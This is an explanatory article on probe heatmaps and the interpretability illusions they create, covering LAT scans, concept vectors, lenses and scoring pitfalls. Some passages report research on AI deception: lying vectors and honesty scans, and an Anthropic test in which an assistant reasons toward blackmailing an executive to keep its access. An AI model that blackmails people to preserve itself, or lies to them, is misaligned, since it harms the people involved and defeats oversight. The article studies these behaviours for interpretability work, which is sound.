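# Probe heatmaps of language models and the illusions they produce

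## What a probe heatmap is

A probe heatmap is a coloured grid that shows how strongly a chosen concept registers inside a language model as it processes a text. The pieces of the text run along one side, and the successive stages of the model run up the other. The colour of each cell gives the concept's score at that piece of text and stage. The concept can be almost anything for which a researcher can collect examples, such as dishonesty, fear or danger. Researchers use the plots to look for lies, signs of distress, or the point at which a model settles on an answer. People can misinterpret a heatmap even when every number in it is correct, and studying the plot more closely does not usually reveal which interpretations are wrong.

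### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a short word and sometimes a fragment ("truthfulness" can come out as "truth", "ful" and "ness"). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model. Each layer does two things at every token position. Its attention part fetches information from this and earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. The layer adds its result to the vector that came in and leaves the rest of that vector in place:

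h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + (whatever layer l computes at position t)

The activation h(t, l) is the value of this running vector at token position t after layer l. A 40-token text in a 60-layer model therefore yields 2,400 activations, one for each cell of a heatmap. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to select the next token.

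### Probes, concept vectors and lenses

A few thousand numbers mean nothing to the eye, so a heatmap needs a rule that turns each activation into a single number. One such rule is a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations with known labels, for example activations from true and from false sentences. It computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is one further number, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.5, 1, −2) and b = 0.3, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. A positive score counts as "has the property" and a negative one as "lacks it"; a standard formula, the logistic function, turns −0.7 into a probability of about 0.33. If the probe also does well on texts outside its training set, the property is decodable, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations. Whether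 the model itself makes any use of it is a separate matter.

A concept vector does the same job, often without training. The researcher averages the activations over texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average over texts that do not, and treats the difference as the concept's direction in activation space. An activation's dot product with that direction measures how far the activation lies along it. A probe's weights w are also a direction, so the two methods produce the same kind of plot, and many papers use "probe" for both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) classes this work as concept-based interpretability, which starts from a high-level concept and searches the activations for it, whereas mechanistic work tries to rebuild the computation from its smallest parts.

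A lens translates an intermediate activation into scores over the model's vocabulary, without needing a concept chosen in advance. The oldest version, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final conversion step directly to the activation. The Jacobian lens is a recent variant. Each cell in a lens heatmap shows either the top-scoring word or the score of one particular word.

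People read two older kinds of plot, saliency maps and attention maps, the same way they read probe heatmaps, by looking for bright patches and asking what the model found there. A saliency map colours the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, by an estimate of how much each part matters to the output. The estimate usually comes from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. An attention map shows the weights with which one token position draws on others. *Why Representation Engineering Works* (Tian, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d). Q and K hold a "query" and a "key" vector of length d for each position, and the softmax makes the weights in each row non-negative and sum to one.

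### Building a LAT scan

The probe heatmap was modeled on Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced with an explicit comparison to brain imaging. The paper's scan for honesty shows each step.

They began by taking true statements from an existing dataset and making two contrasting prompts from each, with a different instruction before the statement. One instruction was to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other was to pretend to be a dishonest person. The statement was identical in both prompts, so any difference in the activations on its tokens had to come from the instruction.

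Next they collected activations by cutting each statement off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and keeping the activation at the last position each time. Every token of the statement therefore supplied one honest and one dishonest vector. They used this procedure only for behaviours such as lying. For a concept that a text can contain more or less of, they used a template that asked how much of the concept a passage contained and ended just before the answer, and they kept only the activation at the final token.

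Then came the subtraction. For pair number i at a given layer, they computed

dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the honest activation and hᵢ⁻ the dishonest one, and ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the results. PCA finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most. The alternating sign looks odd but has a use. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of the cloud, and if all the differences pointed from dishonest to honest, that average would be the very thing the researchers wanted, and the subtraction would delete it. Flipping every second difference puts half of the points on each side of zero, and the line from dishonest to honest becomes the direction of greatest spread. Zou and colleagues call this first principal component the reading vector, v. PCA leaves open which end of the line is which, so they fixed the sign with labels.

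Finally they computed a dot product for every cell,

score(t, l) = v(l)·h(t, l)

with one reading vector per layer, the same for all tokens in that layer, and coloured the grid by the result.

Between 5 and 128 pairs were typically enough, and the method became popular because it needed so little data. However, the direction of greatest spread may not be the concept that the researcher had in mind. On question-answering benchmarks, Zou and colleagues found that a small fraction of runs could do much worse than the average. They attributed this to small samples whose texts happened to share some superficial feature, which PCA then picked up. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes LAT as a scheme that can use either PCA or a supervised linear probe. With either one, every cell gets a colour, because any activation has a dot product with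 any vector of the same length.

### The honesty scans

Zou and colleagues' best-known scans are of Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model. The reading vector had already distinguished held-out examples of instructed honesty from examples of instructed dishonesty with more than 90% accuracy. The scans were a harder test because the prompts described a situation without telling the model to be honest or dishonest. In the left-hand panel, the user asks the model to imagine that it copied a friend's homework and to say what it would tell the teacher, and the model generates a confession. In the right-hand panel, the user asks it to imagine that it killed a person and does not want to get caught, and it generates a claim of self-defence for the police. Each panel covers the first 40 tokens of the reply.

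According to the caption, the plot shows truth-telling on the left and lying on the right, where it "prominently exhibits a higher level of deceptive neural activity". The main text describes the result more cautiously, as a discernible contrast that suggests a potential use in lie detection.

The contrast is real but is weaker evidence about lying than the caption implies. The reading vector came from matched pairs of texts that differ only in the property of interest, whereas the two panels differ in nearly everything, including the subject, the seriousness of the act, the person addressed and the vocabulary. A vector that responded partly to violence or to talk of the police could produce the same two pictures. The label "lying" is also an interpretation. The caption describes the reply as a denial of the killing, but the reply admits the killing and disputes only the motive, and the prompt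 never rules out self-defence.

A result in the same paper suggests that this worry has some basis. The researchers' similar indicator for immorality flagged the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs. They suggested that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral acts, compared this to effects they had seen with the honesty detector, and said that the indicator may not reliably track intent. They also wrote that reading techniques such as LAT show only a correlation between activity and a concept, and that causal conclusions need other experiments.

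### Plots from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Tian and colleagues applied LAT scans to Idefics2-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. Their scans show tokens along the bottom and layers up the side, with a color scale from blue to red.

The most elaborate recent examples come from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built concept vectors for 171 emotion words in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories per emotion about a character who feels it, and averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward. They subtracted the mean over all the emotions from each emotion's average. They then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text, because they had found that features unrelated to emotion could influence the scores.

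Most of their plots print a transcript and shade each token red or blue by its score at one layer, about two thirds of the way up the model, so they show a single row of the full grid. One transcript comes from a test in which an AI assistant called Alex discovers that the executive who is about to restrict its access is having an affair. The "desperate" vector scores low on the opening emails, rises sharply where the executive begs a colleague to keep the secret, stays high while the model writes out its reasoning toward blackmail, and falls at the end. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as desperation that accompanies the decision, and as urgency beneath a professionally worded email. But the first steep rise occurs during another character's plea, so a red token can reflect either desperation in the text or something about the assistant. Their case also rested on an experiment in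 which they added the vector to the activations and measured a higher rate of blackmail.

They also printed full grids. One plots the difference in the "terrified" score, at each token and layer, between two prompts in which a user feels great after taking Tylenol. The prompts are identical except that one dose is 1,000 mg and the other is a dangerous 8,000 mg. The early layers show no clear difference, even at the digit that changed. In the later layers a difference grows, and it peaks just before the assistant's reply begins. Because the prompts are nearly identical, this comparison rules out many of the rival explanations that the honesty scans left open.

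Such plots also appear in the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview tracks several emotion vectors through a session in which a broken command-line tool returned nothing over 847 attempts. It shades each word of one passage, 100,000 tokens in, by its "frustrated" score. The "desperate" score rose gradually over the session. The model was also writing code comments such as "This is getting desperate", so a reader could have inferred much of this from the text alone. Anthropic advises caution with these readings because the vectors respond to emotion concepts that belong to any character in the text, including the user and fictional people, and mostly reflect the current passage and upcoming words.

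### Why the grid reads like a record of thinking

An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks valid but does not reflect what the model computes. The term goes back to a study of BERT, an early language model from Google. The scores in a probe heatmap are plain arithmetic, but captions such as "here the model realises that" or "by this layer it has decided to" can be illusions. If the honesty vector actually responded to violence, the right-hand scan would still plot the dot products accurately, but the interpretation "the model is lying" would be an illusion.

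The layout encourages sentences of that form. Text runs from left to right, so the horizontal axis looks like time. Layers run in the order the model applies them, so the vertical axis looks like the progress of a thought from first impression to conclusion. A patch of colour that starts low on the left and spreads up and to the right then looks like an idea that arrives and takes hold. The words of the text are printed beneath the heatmap, and they provide events and characters for a story about the pattern.

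Layer 20 runs after layer 19, and a token position can draw only on itself and on positions to its left, so both axes reflect how the model computes. But the horizontal axis represents time only while the model is generating text. When the model processes a prompt, it handles all the positions together, one layer after another, so a bright cell high up in the fifth column is computed later than a bright cell low down in the thirtieth.

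Continuous streaks of colour can also mislead. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so neighbouring layers tend to hold similar vectors, and Tian and colleagues found that adjacent layers grow more similar toward the top of the model. A tall streak of one colour may therefore show little more than a value that one early layer wrote and later layers left unchanged. A long horizontal band consists of separate readings, one from each token's vector, though it looks like a lasting state of mind. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a vector that would steadily track a character's emotion through a conversation and did not find a convincing one. Their emotion vectors tracked the emotion relevant to the current phrase, and the researchers concluded that any lasting state must take some other form, perhaps one that the model retrieves through attention when needed.

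## Deciding what the plot is meant to show

The caption "the model thinks of X here" looks like one claim about a bright cell, but it combines five:

1. This cell scores higher on X than comparable cells.
2. X is decodable at this token position and layer.
3. The model computed X and did not simply inherit it from the input words.
4. Later computation uses X.
5. X first arises here.

A bright cell on its own supports only the claim that it scores higher than its neighbours. The rest need other experiments.

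### What each claim needs

Even brightness needs a fair comparison, ideally between matched texts such as the Tylenol prompts.

Decodability has to be tested across many texts, and a single bright cell is only one item in that test. The result also depends on the probe and on the dataset used to train and test it, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses. "Decodable" therefore means "decodable by this kind of probe on texts like these".

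A probe can succeed without the model having computed anything. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may do well only because the activation identifies the word. A probe that has learned that "dog" is a noun can label it correctly without using anything the layers computed. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) likewise notes that probes can reach high accuracy by memorising word identities. One check is to run the same measurement on the static embedding, the vector a token receives before the first layer, which is the same in every text. Comparing the model with a network of random weights serves a similar purpose. It also helps to use texts that imply X without any word for it, since attention can copy such a word from elsewhere in the sentence.

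To show that later computation uses X, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, explain why with an analogy. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. The mainstream philosophical theories they draw on hold that an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can be wrong about the feature. Ordinary probing tests only the first condition, and a variable can meet that condition without being used. In small models trained on bracket sequences, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found three decodable variables,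 of which the models used only one.

A claim that X first arises at some layer is the hardest to support, because it also requires evidence that X was absent earlier.

### "Michael Jordan plays the sport of"

Suppose a heatmap for "basketball" is bright at the token "Jordan" in this prompt. Later words cannot affect earlier positions, so the activations at "Jordan" are the same whether the text continues with "plays the sport of" or "was born in". The cell would be just as bright in a prompt whose answer is a place, so its brightness doesn't show that the model has already planned its answer.

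The model is probably looking up stored facts about Michael Jordan. Attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the two names together identify him, and the feed-forward networks add many facts about him, such as his links to basketball and Chicago. Any of them might be useful later in the text.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) measured this process in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 factual prompts per model that the model completed correctly. The researchers applied the logit lens at the last token of the subject's name, took the 50 top-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included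 "football", "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "Award". A heatmap for any of those words would have a bright cell at "Montana".

In the same study, Geva and colleagues tested whether the static embeddings already contained the facts. The best single token of a name averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, so some of the information was present before the first layer, and the layers added the rest. By switching off parts of the network, the researchers traced most of the added information to the early feed-forward layers.

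They also tested whether the model uses the activations at the subject's name, by preventing the final token position from attending to the subject's tokens over a window of several layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. So the final position first receives information about what is being asked, and then information about the subject. The experiment shows that the answer depends on the activations at the subject's name, but not that it depends on the direction for "basketball" in particular, because the block stops all the information passing along that route.

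A second bright patch would probably appear at the final token, "of", where the model does have to predict a sport. But "basketball" could brighten there just because the prompt asks for a sport. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that feed-forward layers at the final position often raise the scores of many answers of the requested kind without favouring the correct one. To check for this, a researcher would need to plot "tennis" and "football" as well.

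### Four kinds of experiment

Zou and colleagues sort the evidence for a reading vector into four kinds, which match some of the five claims and miss others.

| Kind of evidence | What the researcher does | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Measures how well the score predicts the concept, on familiar and unfamiliar data | Higher scores; decodability |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or suppresses the activity and compares the behaviour with a baseline | A causal effect on the output, which is part of the case for use |
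| Termination | Removes the activity and measures the loss of performance | Use: the model needs this activity |
| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, restores only this activity and measures how much performance returns | Use: this activity is enough |

None of the four tests distinguishes information the model computes from information it inherits, since a direction that came straight from the word embeddings could pass all of them. They provide evidence about the layer where the information first appears only if the researcher repeats them at each layer.

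An experiment in the same paper shows how much the kinds of evidence can differ. Zou and colleagues looked in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B for a direction representing utility, roughly how good a situation is for the person in it. They found candidate directions by several methods and tested each in three ways. For correlation, they measured how well the direction distinguished the better of two scenarios. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios short, had the model continue each one with the direction added and again with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive. For termination, they removed the direction and measured the fall in accuracy.

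Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, gave the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing that direction changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. A heatmap drawn with it would therefore have revealed very little about what drives the model's output. Another method, called Prompt Difference, gave a direction that classified and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss. The simple difference between the two class averages did best overall.

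### Where a concept first appears

Captions such as "the concept emerges at layer 12" rest on a threshold, even if nobody mentions one. Take an invented set of probe accuracies for a yes-or-no property, where guessing gives 50% and layer 0 is the static embedding:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 55% | 61% | 68% | 74% | 79% | 84% | 88% | 91% | 92% |

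With a threshold of 60%, the property first appears at layer 2, with 75% at layer 5, and with 90% at layer 8. Accuracy rises most steeply at layer 3. The result also depends on chance. With 200 test examples, an accuracy of 79% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a threshold of 80% could give layer 5 in one sample and layer 6 in the next. A colour scale has the same effect, because readers judge by eye which shade counts as "on".

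Sometimes a probe's accuracy does not rise across layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used a probe to distinguish two tasks in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images. The tasks used different vocabulary, and the probe was at its ceiling at every layer, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. A narrower probe, restricted to one direction, was informative across early layers 0 to 15 and did not single out layer 5 either.

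A convincing claim that X begins at a particular layer needs a jump that is large compared with the noise and persists across different thresholds, probes and datasets. It also needs an intervention showing that X doesn't appear in later layers when that layer's contribution is removed. Geva and colleagues came close to such an intervention when they switched off the feed-forward updates for ten layers at a time and measured how many facts about the subject were still readable.

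### Whether BERT repeats the classical pipeline

The best-known dispute about onset concerns BERT. Older language software often labelled each word's part of speech first, then worked out the grammar, then identified who did what to whom, and finally matched expressions that refer to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers encode this information in the same order.

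They trained classifiers for eight labelling tasks on the 24-layer version of the model and used two measures of where each task belongs. One let a classifier learn how much weight to give each layer, and took the average layer under those weights. The other gave a series of classifiers access to one more layer each time. If Δ(l) is the improvement in score when layer l becomes available, then

expected layer = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

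with both sums starting at layer 1. Treating the invented accuracies above as such scores gives an expected layer of 4.4, a different answer again from any of the thresholds.

Both measures put the tasks in broadly the expected order, but in different layers. For many tasks the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggested that shallow cues are enough to classify the easy examples in early layers. They also found that individual sentences did not always follow the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled "toronto" as a place, then relabelled it as an organisation (the team) after identifying it as the thing being smoked. Tenney and colleagues cautioned that a probe can find a pattern without showing how the model uses it, and can miss a pattern that is present.

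The choice of examples mattered a great deal. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) confirmed the original measurements but also examined context length, the number of tokens a prediction has to span. Within every range of lengths, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But the order reversed when the dataset paired long dependencies (nine tokens or more) with short names (three to five). Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths.

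In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) then challenged the statistics. The expected layers correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (0.93), but the averages from the learned weights correlated only weakly (0.32). They also objected to using the expected layer, because layer numbers are ranks and should not be averaged like quantities. In addition, the information for the most semantic tasks was spread over nearly the whole network, so an average layer described no real location. For six of the eight tasks, the largest improvement came at the first layer. They also re-examined another study's results, in which accuracy at detecting verb tense differed by only 0.3% between a middle layer and a top one.

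Niu and colleagues also built their own probe, which learned weights over token positions as well as layers, and ran it with 20 random seeds on ten tasks. The rank correlation between layer and pipeline stage was 0.50, but fell to 0.13 when they excluded surface properties such as sentence length. The favoured layer varied across sentences and seeds.

Surface properties seem to sit in the lower layers of BERT, but it is uncertain whether grammar comes before meaning. Even a well-established order would only show where probes can decode each property. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that the stronger reading, on which the order shows where the model represents each property, assumes that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it.

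### A layer-by-layer story of lying

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give an account of the same form in *Can LLMs Lie?* and support it with interventions. They built lying vectors for the 32-layer chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 200 pairs of prompts, such as a request to describe the capital of France factually and a request to describe it but say that it is Berlin. They plotted the scores by layer and token for a truthful and an untruthful answer about artificial intelligence. They described three stages: layers 0 to 10 do fundamental and truth-oriented processing, layers 10 to 15 handle the request to lie, and the layers above improve the lie.

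The heatmap supports the claim that the untruthful answer scored higher than the truthful one, mainly in the deeper layers. The evidence that the signal can be decoded comes from outside the heatmap and is incomplete. In layers 10 to 15, the vectors ordered all 200 pairs correctly, but they had been computed from those same pairs, and Huan and colleagues did not test the signal as a lie detector on new texts. The plot also can't show that the model computed anything like an intention to deceive, because the untruthful prompts contained an instruction to say something false and the score may reflect that instruction. The stages are a claim about where the signal begins, based on a single pair of answers. Huan and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that more robust claims might take thousands of prompts.

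Their interventions support stronger conclusions. They told the model to lie in one-word answers to questions such as what the capital of Australia is, and concentrated on the template tokens, the fixed markers that a chat system inserts between the user's question and the model's reply. Switching off feed-forward layers at those tokens, five at a time within roughly the first 15 layers, sharply reduced lying, and the model often gave the true answer instead. This had much less effect when the model had been asked for the truth. Lying also fell when they stopped the template tokens from attending to "Australia" (around layer 10) or to words such as "lie" (around layers 11 and 12). Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the rate of ordinary factual errors.

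This is good evidence that the model assembles the lie from the subject and the instruction, and that its answer depends on the result. In Zou and colleagues' terms it is termination evidence, although the parts of the network it concerns may carry much besides the plotted score. A steering experiment tested the plotted direction itself. Pushing the activations toward honesty in layers 10 to 15 raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and pushing the other way reduced it to zero. This manipulation evidence shows that the direction can influence lying, but not that the model relies on it without steering.

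The interventions fit the three stages less well. Switching off feed-forward layers disrupted lying most when the layers were around layer 2, well inside the region that was dark in the heatmap and where truth-oriented processing was supposed to happen. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the heatmap covered the tokens of the reply and the intervention acted on the template tokens before it. But the dark band is not evidence that those early layers play no part in the lie.

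A logit-lens plot in the same paper raises a similar problem. It showed wrong answers such as "Sydney" at the template tokens, before the reply began. Huan and colleagues called this rehearsal. They also found rehearsal when the model was telling the truth, and in the lying prompt the lens gave the correct answer, "Canberra", at the question mark.

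## Computing, colouring and selecting the scores

To make a probe heatmap, a researcher has to choose how to turn each activation into a score, which direction to use at each layer, what to subtract, how to colour the result and which text to show. Any of these choices can create or remove the pattern described in the caption.

### Three stories from one set of activations

The usual score is the projection, which is the dot product of the activation with a direction of length one. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the activation, so it depends only on the angle between the two:

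cosine = v·h / (‖v‖ ‖h‖)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine lies between −1 and 1. A third option is the rank, which keeps only the order of the scores, for example whether a token scores first or fortieth among the tokens at its layer.

In an example where activations have two entries and the direction is (1, 0), the projection is the first entry. One token has the activation (2, 0) at layer 5 and (8, 15) at layer 30. The mean over all tokens is (0, 0) at layer 5 and (6, 15) at layer 30.

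| Score | Layer 5 | Layer 30 | Apparent story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 2 | 8 | The concept grows stronger |
| Cosine | 2/2 = 1 | 8/17 = 0.47 | The concept fades |
| Projection after subtracting the mean | 2 | 2 | Nothing changes |
| Cosine after subtracting the mean | 1 | 1 | Nothing changes |

All of these numbers are correct. The projection rises because the average token has moved 6 units along the direction, and this token has moved with it. The cosine falls because the tokens have also gained a large second entry unrelated to the concept. This token stays 2 units above the average token at both layers, so the mean-subtracted projection is the relevant score for the claim that it scores higher than its neighbours.

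If the token has the highest projection in both rows, its rank also stays the same. But some token always ranks first, so a plot of ranks has a brightest cell in every row even when the text is unrelated to the concept. Ranking each score against a large sample of ordinary text avoids this, although in a lens heatmap common words may still rank high almost everywhere.

### Why activations grow with depth

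Activations in real models also tend to get longer from layer to layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the formulas for the standard design:

h(i + 1) = h(i) + F(RMSNorm(h(i)))

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

F is the computation of one attention or feed-forward block, and d is the number of entries in the activation. RMSNorm rescales the activation to length √d before the block uses it, so the block would receive the same input if h were ten times as long. The running vector itself is not rescaled. It accumulates the blocks' outputs at full size, so its length grows with depth, as *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) explains. If each block added a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the total would have length 2 after four additions and 3 after nine. Growth can also compound, because a later block has to add a larger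 vector to turn a long activation by the same angle. At 4.5% growth per layer, an activation would be almost six times as long after 40 layers.

A heatmap of raw projections will therefore often get more vivid toward the top even if the concept's share of the activation stays the same. Cosine removes this effect and seems to lose little useful information. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes trained on activations rescaled to length one were almost as accurate as probes trained on raw activations, while probes trained on the lengths alone were near chance. This was true even in Google's Gemma models, where lengths vary much more than in Llama or Qwen.

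Cosine also measures how much of the concept the next block receives. Ignoring some learned scaling weights, the projection of that block's input is √d times the cosine. In the example, the layer-30 activation has four times the projection of the layer-5 activation but gives the next block less than half as much of the concept.

### A few enormous numbers

Cosine fails in a different way when a few entries of the activation are far larger than the rest. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four older models with 768 entries per activation. They calculated how much each entry contributed to the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single entry contributed more than 99%. In XLNet's last layer, one entry averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

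Timkey and van Schijndel called these entries rogue dimensions. When they deleted the top one from layer 11 of BERT, the cosines computed from the remaining 767 entries explained less than 5% of the variance in the original cosines. When they set entries to zero one at a time, they found that the model's predictions did not depend mainly on the entries that dominated the cosine. The rogue entries correlated strongly with token position and punctuation.

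These figures may overstate the damage to a probe heatmap, because its cosines compare an activation with a concept vector, not with another activation. If the concept vector is the difference between two averages, a rogue entry that is large in both will mostly cancel out. But the entry still increases ‖h‖, which pushes the cosine toward zero wherever the entry is large. If it is large at commas, for example, the heatmap could dim at every comma.

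In newer models, the largest values occur at only a few tokens. Sun and colleagues traced these "massive activations" through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add values several orders of magnitude above normal to a few entries of the residual stream, where they stay until a late block adds roughly the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of two blocks each, block 4 adds them and block 62 cancels them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the activations' size barely changes through the middle of the network. Earlier work summarised in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) found that they appear mostly at the first token or at delimiters, and always in the same entries.

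Suppose one entry at the first token is 1,000, and the concept direction gives that entry a weight of 0.02. The entry then adds 20 to the projection, while other tokens in the plot score between −2 and 2. The heatmap will show a solid stripe over the first token that begins in layer 2 and disappears just before the output. Sun and colleagues found that the activations of these tokens are nearly constant across prompts, so much the same stripe would appear over almost any prompt. A reader who doesn't know this could mistake the stripe for a concept that the model represents from the start and resolves as it answers.

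The simplest remedy is to leave such tokens out of the averages and the colour range, and to draw them in grey. Not every special token should be removed, because Huan and colleagues could disrupt a lie at the template tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, excluded template tokens from the data for one of their probes because they made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the signal. This justifies leaving them out of training, but a heatmap can still show them.

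### Which mean to subtract

Even without rogue entries, activations are usually centred some distance from the origin, which makes them look more alike than they are. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare the effect to a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction as seen from Earth. They grouped activations from layer 6 of the small model Pythia-160m into clusters. Subtracting the overall mean reduced the average cosine between the cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002.

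Researchers disagree about whether to standardise, which means also dividing each entry by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend it, and found that it brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. Brzozowski and Chung consider subtracting the mean sufficient. They object that standardising depends on the coordinate system in which the model stores its activations, which is arbitrary for the residual stream. Their objection is sound in principle, but rogue dimensions lie along particular coordinates and have unusually high variance as well as a large mean. Subtracting the mean removes the constant part of a rogue entry but leaves its fluctuations. If standardising changes the heatmap substantially, a few entries are probably responsible and worth identifying.

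The choice of mean matters as much as the decision to subtract one. The most convenient mean is the average over the tokens in the plot, but subtracting it sets the average of every row to zero. Scores of 8, 9 and 10 become −1, 0 and 1, and so do scores of 0, 1 and 2. A reply that was dishonest throughout would therefore look no more dishonest than a truthful one, and each would have some red tokens and some blue. A mean taken from other texts avoids this problem, though the colours then depend on which texts are used. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) subtracts a separate mean for each cluster of similar examples, to remove what the cluster has in common. This helps if the shared part is a nuisance such as topic or format, but if the cluster also shares the concept being measured, the subtraction removes that too. The choice matters in practice for Gemma models, whose activations have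 needed centring before the scores made sense.

### One direction for all layers, or one per layer

A researcher can apply one direction to the whole grid or, like Zou and colleagues, compute a new one for each layer. Because a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, scoring every row with the same direction doesn't necessarily make the rows comparable.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how much concept vectors change direction across layers, using 17 concepts in each of 29 models. Henry computed a vector for each concept at every layer, then compared the vectors at the start and end of a stretch of layers around a peak in the separation between texts with and without the concept. The average cosine between them was 0.285, and in 15% of the 493 combinations it was below 0.1, which is close to a right angle. Sampling noise can't explain this, since the noise floor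 was a cosine of 0.970.

Suppose a concept has a constant strength of 10 while its direction turns by this average amount. The direction from the end of the stretch, applied at the beginning, will give a score of 2.85, so the plot will show the concept more than tripling in strength though only its direction has changed. Using a single direction across layers therefore tends to produce a bright band around the layer it came from.

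Using one direction per layer solves this, but then each row has its own scale. If all the activations double in length, a concept vector computed from them doubles too, so its dot product with an activation quadruples unless the researcher rescales each direction to length one. The zero point can also differ. Bajwa and Poesio point out that scores from logistic regression are centred at zero but raw projections onto a difference of averages are not, so a threshold chosen for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

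For their steering experiments, they calibrated each direction so that a strength of 1 would move the average activation without the behaviour onto the average with it. A heatmap could use the same unit:

score(t, l) = [v(l)·(h(t, l) − μ⁻(l))] / [v(l)·(μ⁺(l) − μ⁻(l))]

where μ⁻ and μ⁺ are the average activations without and with the concept. At every layer, 0 then means "like the average text without the concept" and 1 means "like the average text with it". In the earlier example, if μ⁻ is (0, 0) at layer 5 and (6, 15) at layer 30, and μ⁺ is (2, 0) and (8, 15), the token scores 1 at both layers.

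This calibration breaks down at layers where the two averages hardly differ, because dividing by such a small difference amplifies the noise. Plotting each layer's accuracy on new texts beside its row would help readers see which rows deserve attention, and rows with accuracy near 50% could be grey.

### Training at one position and scoring them all

Researchers train many probes on one vector per text, either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. They then apply these probes to every token to draw a heatmap. This assumes a direction that works for the whole text also works at each token.

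*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a version of this assumption on the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. The researchers fitted directions at the last token, then scored new texts either at the last token only or at every token, keeping the maximum. Keeping the maximum did worse in every case. They explain that activations at earlier tokens have different averages and spread, so a direction fitted at the last token doesn't transfer to them. They did not try directions fitted on all the tokens, which might do better.

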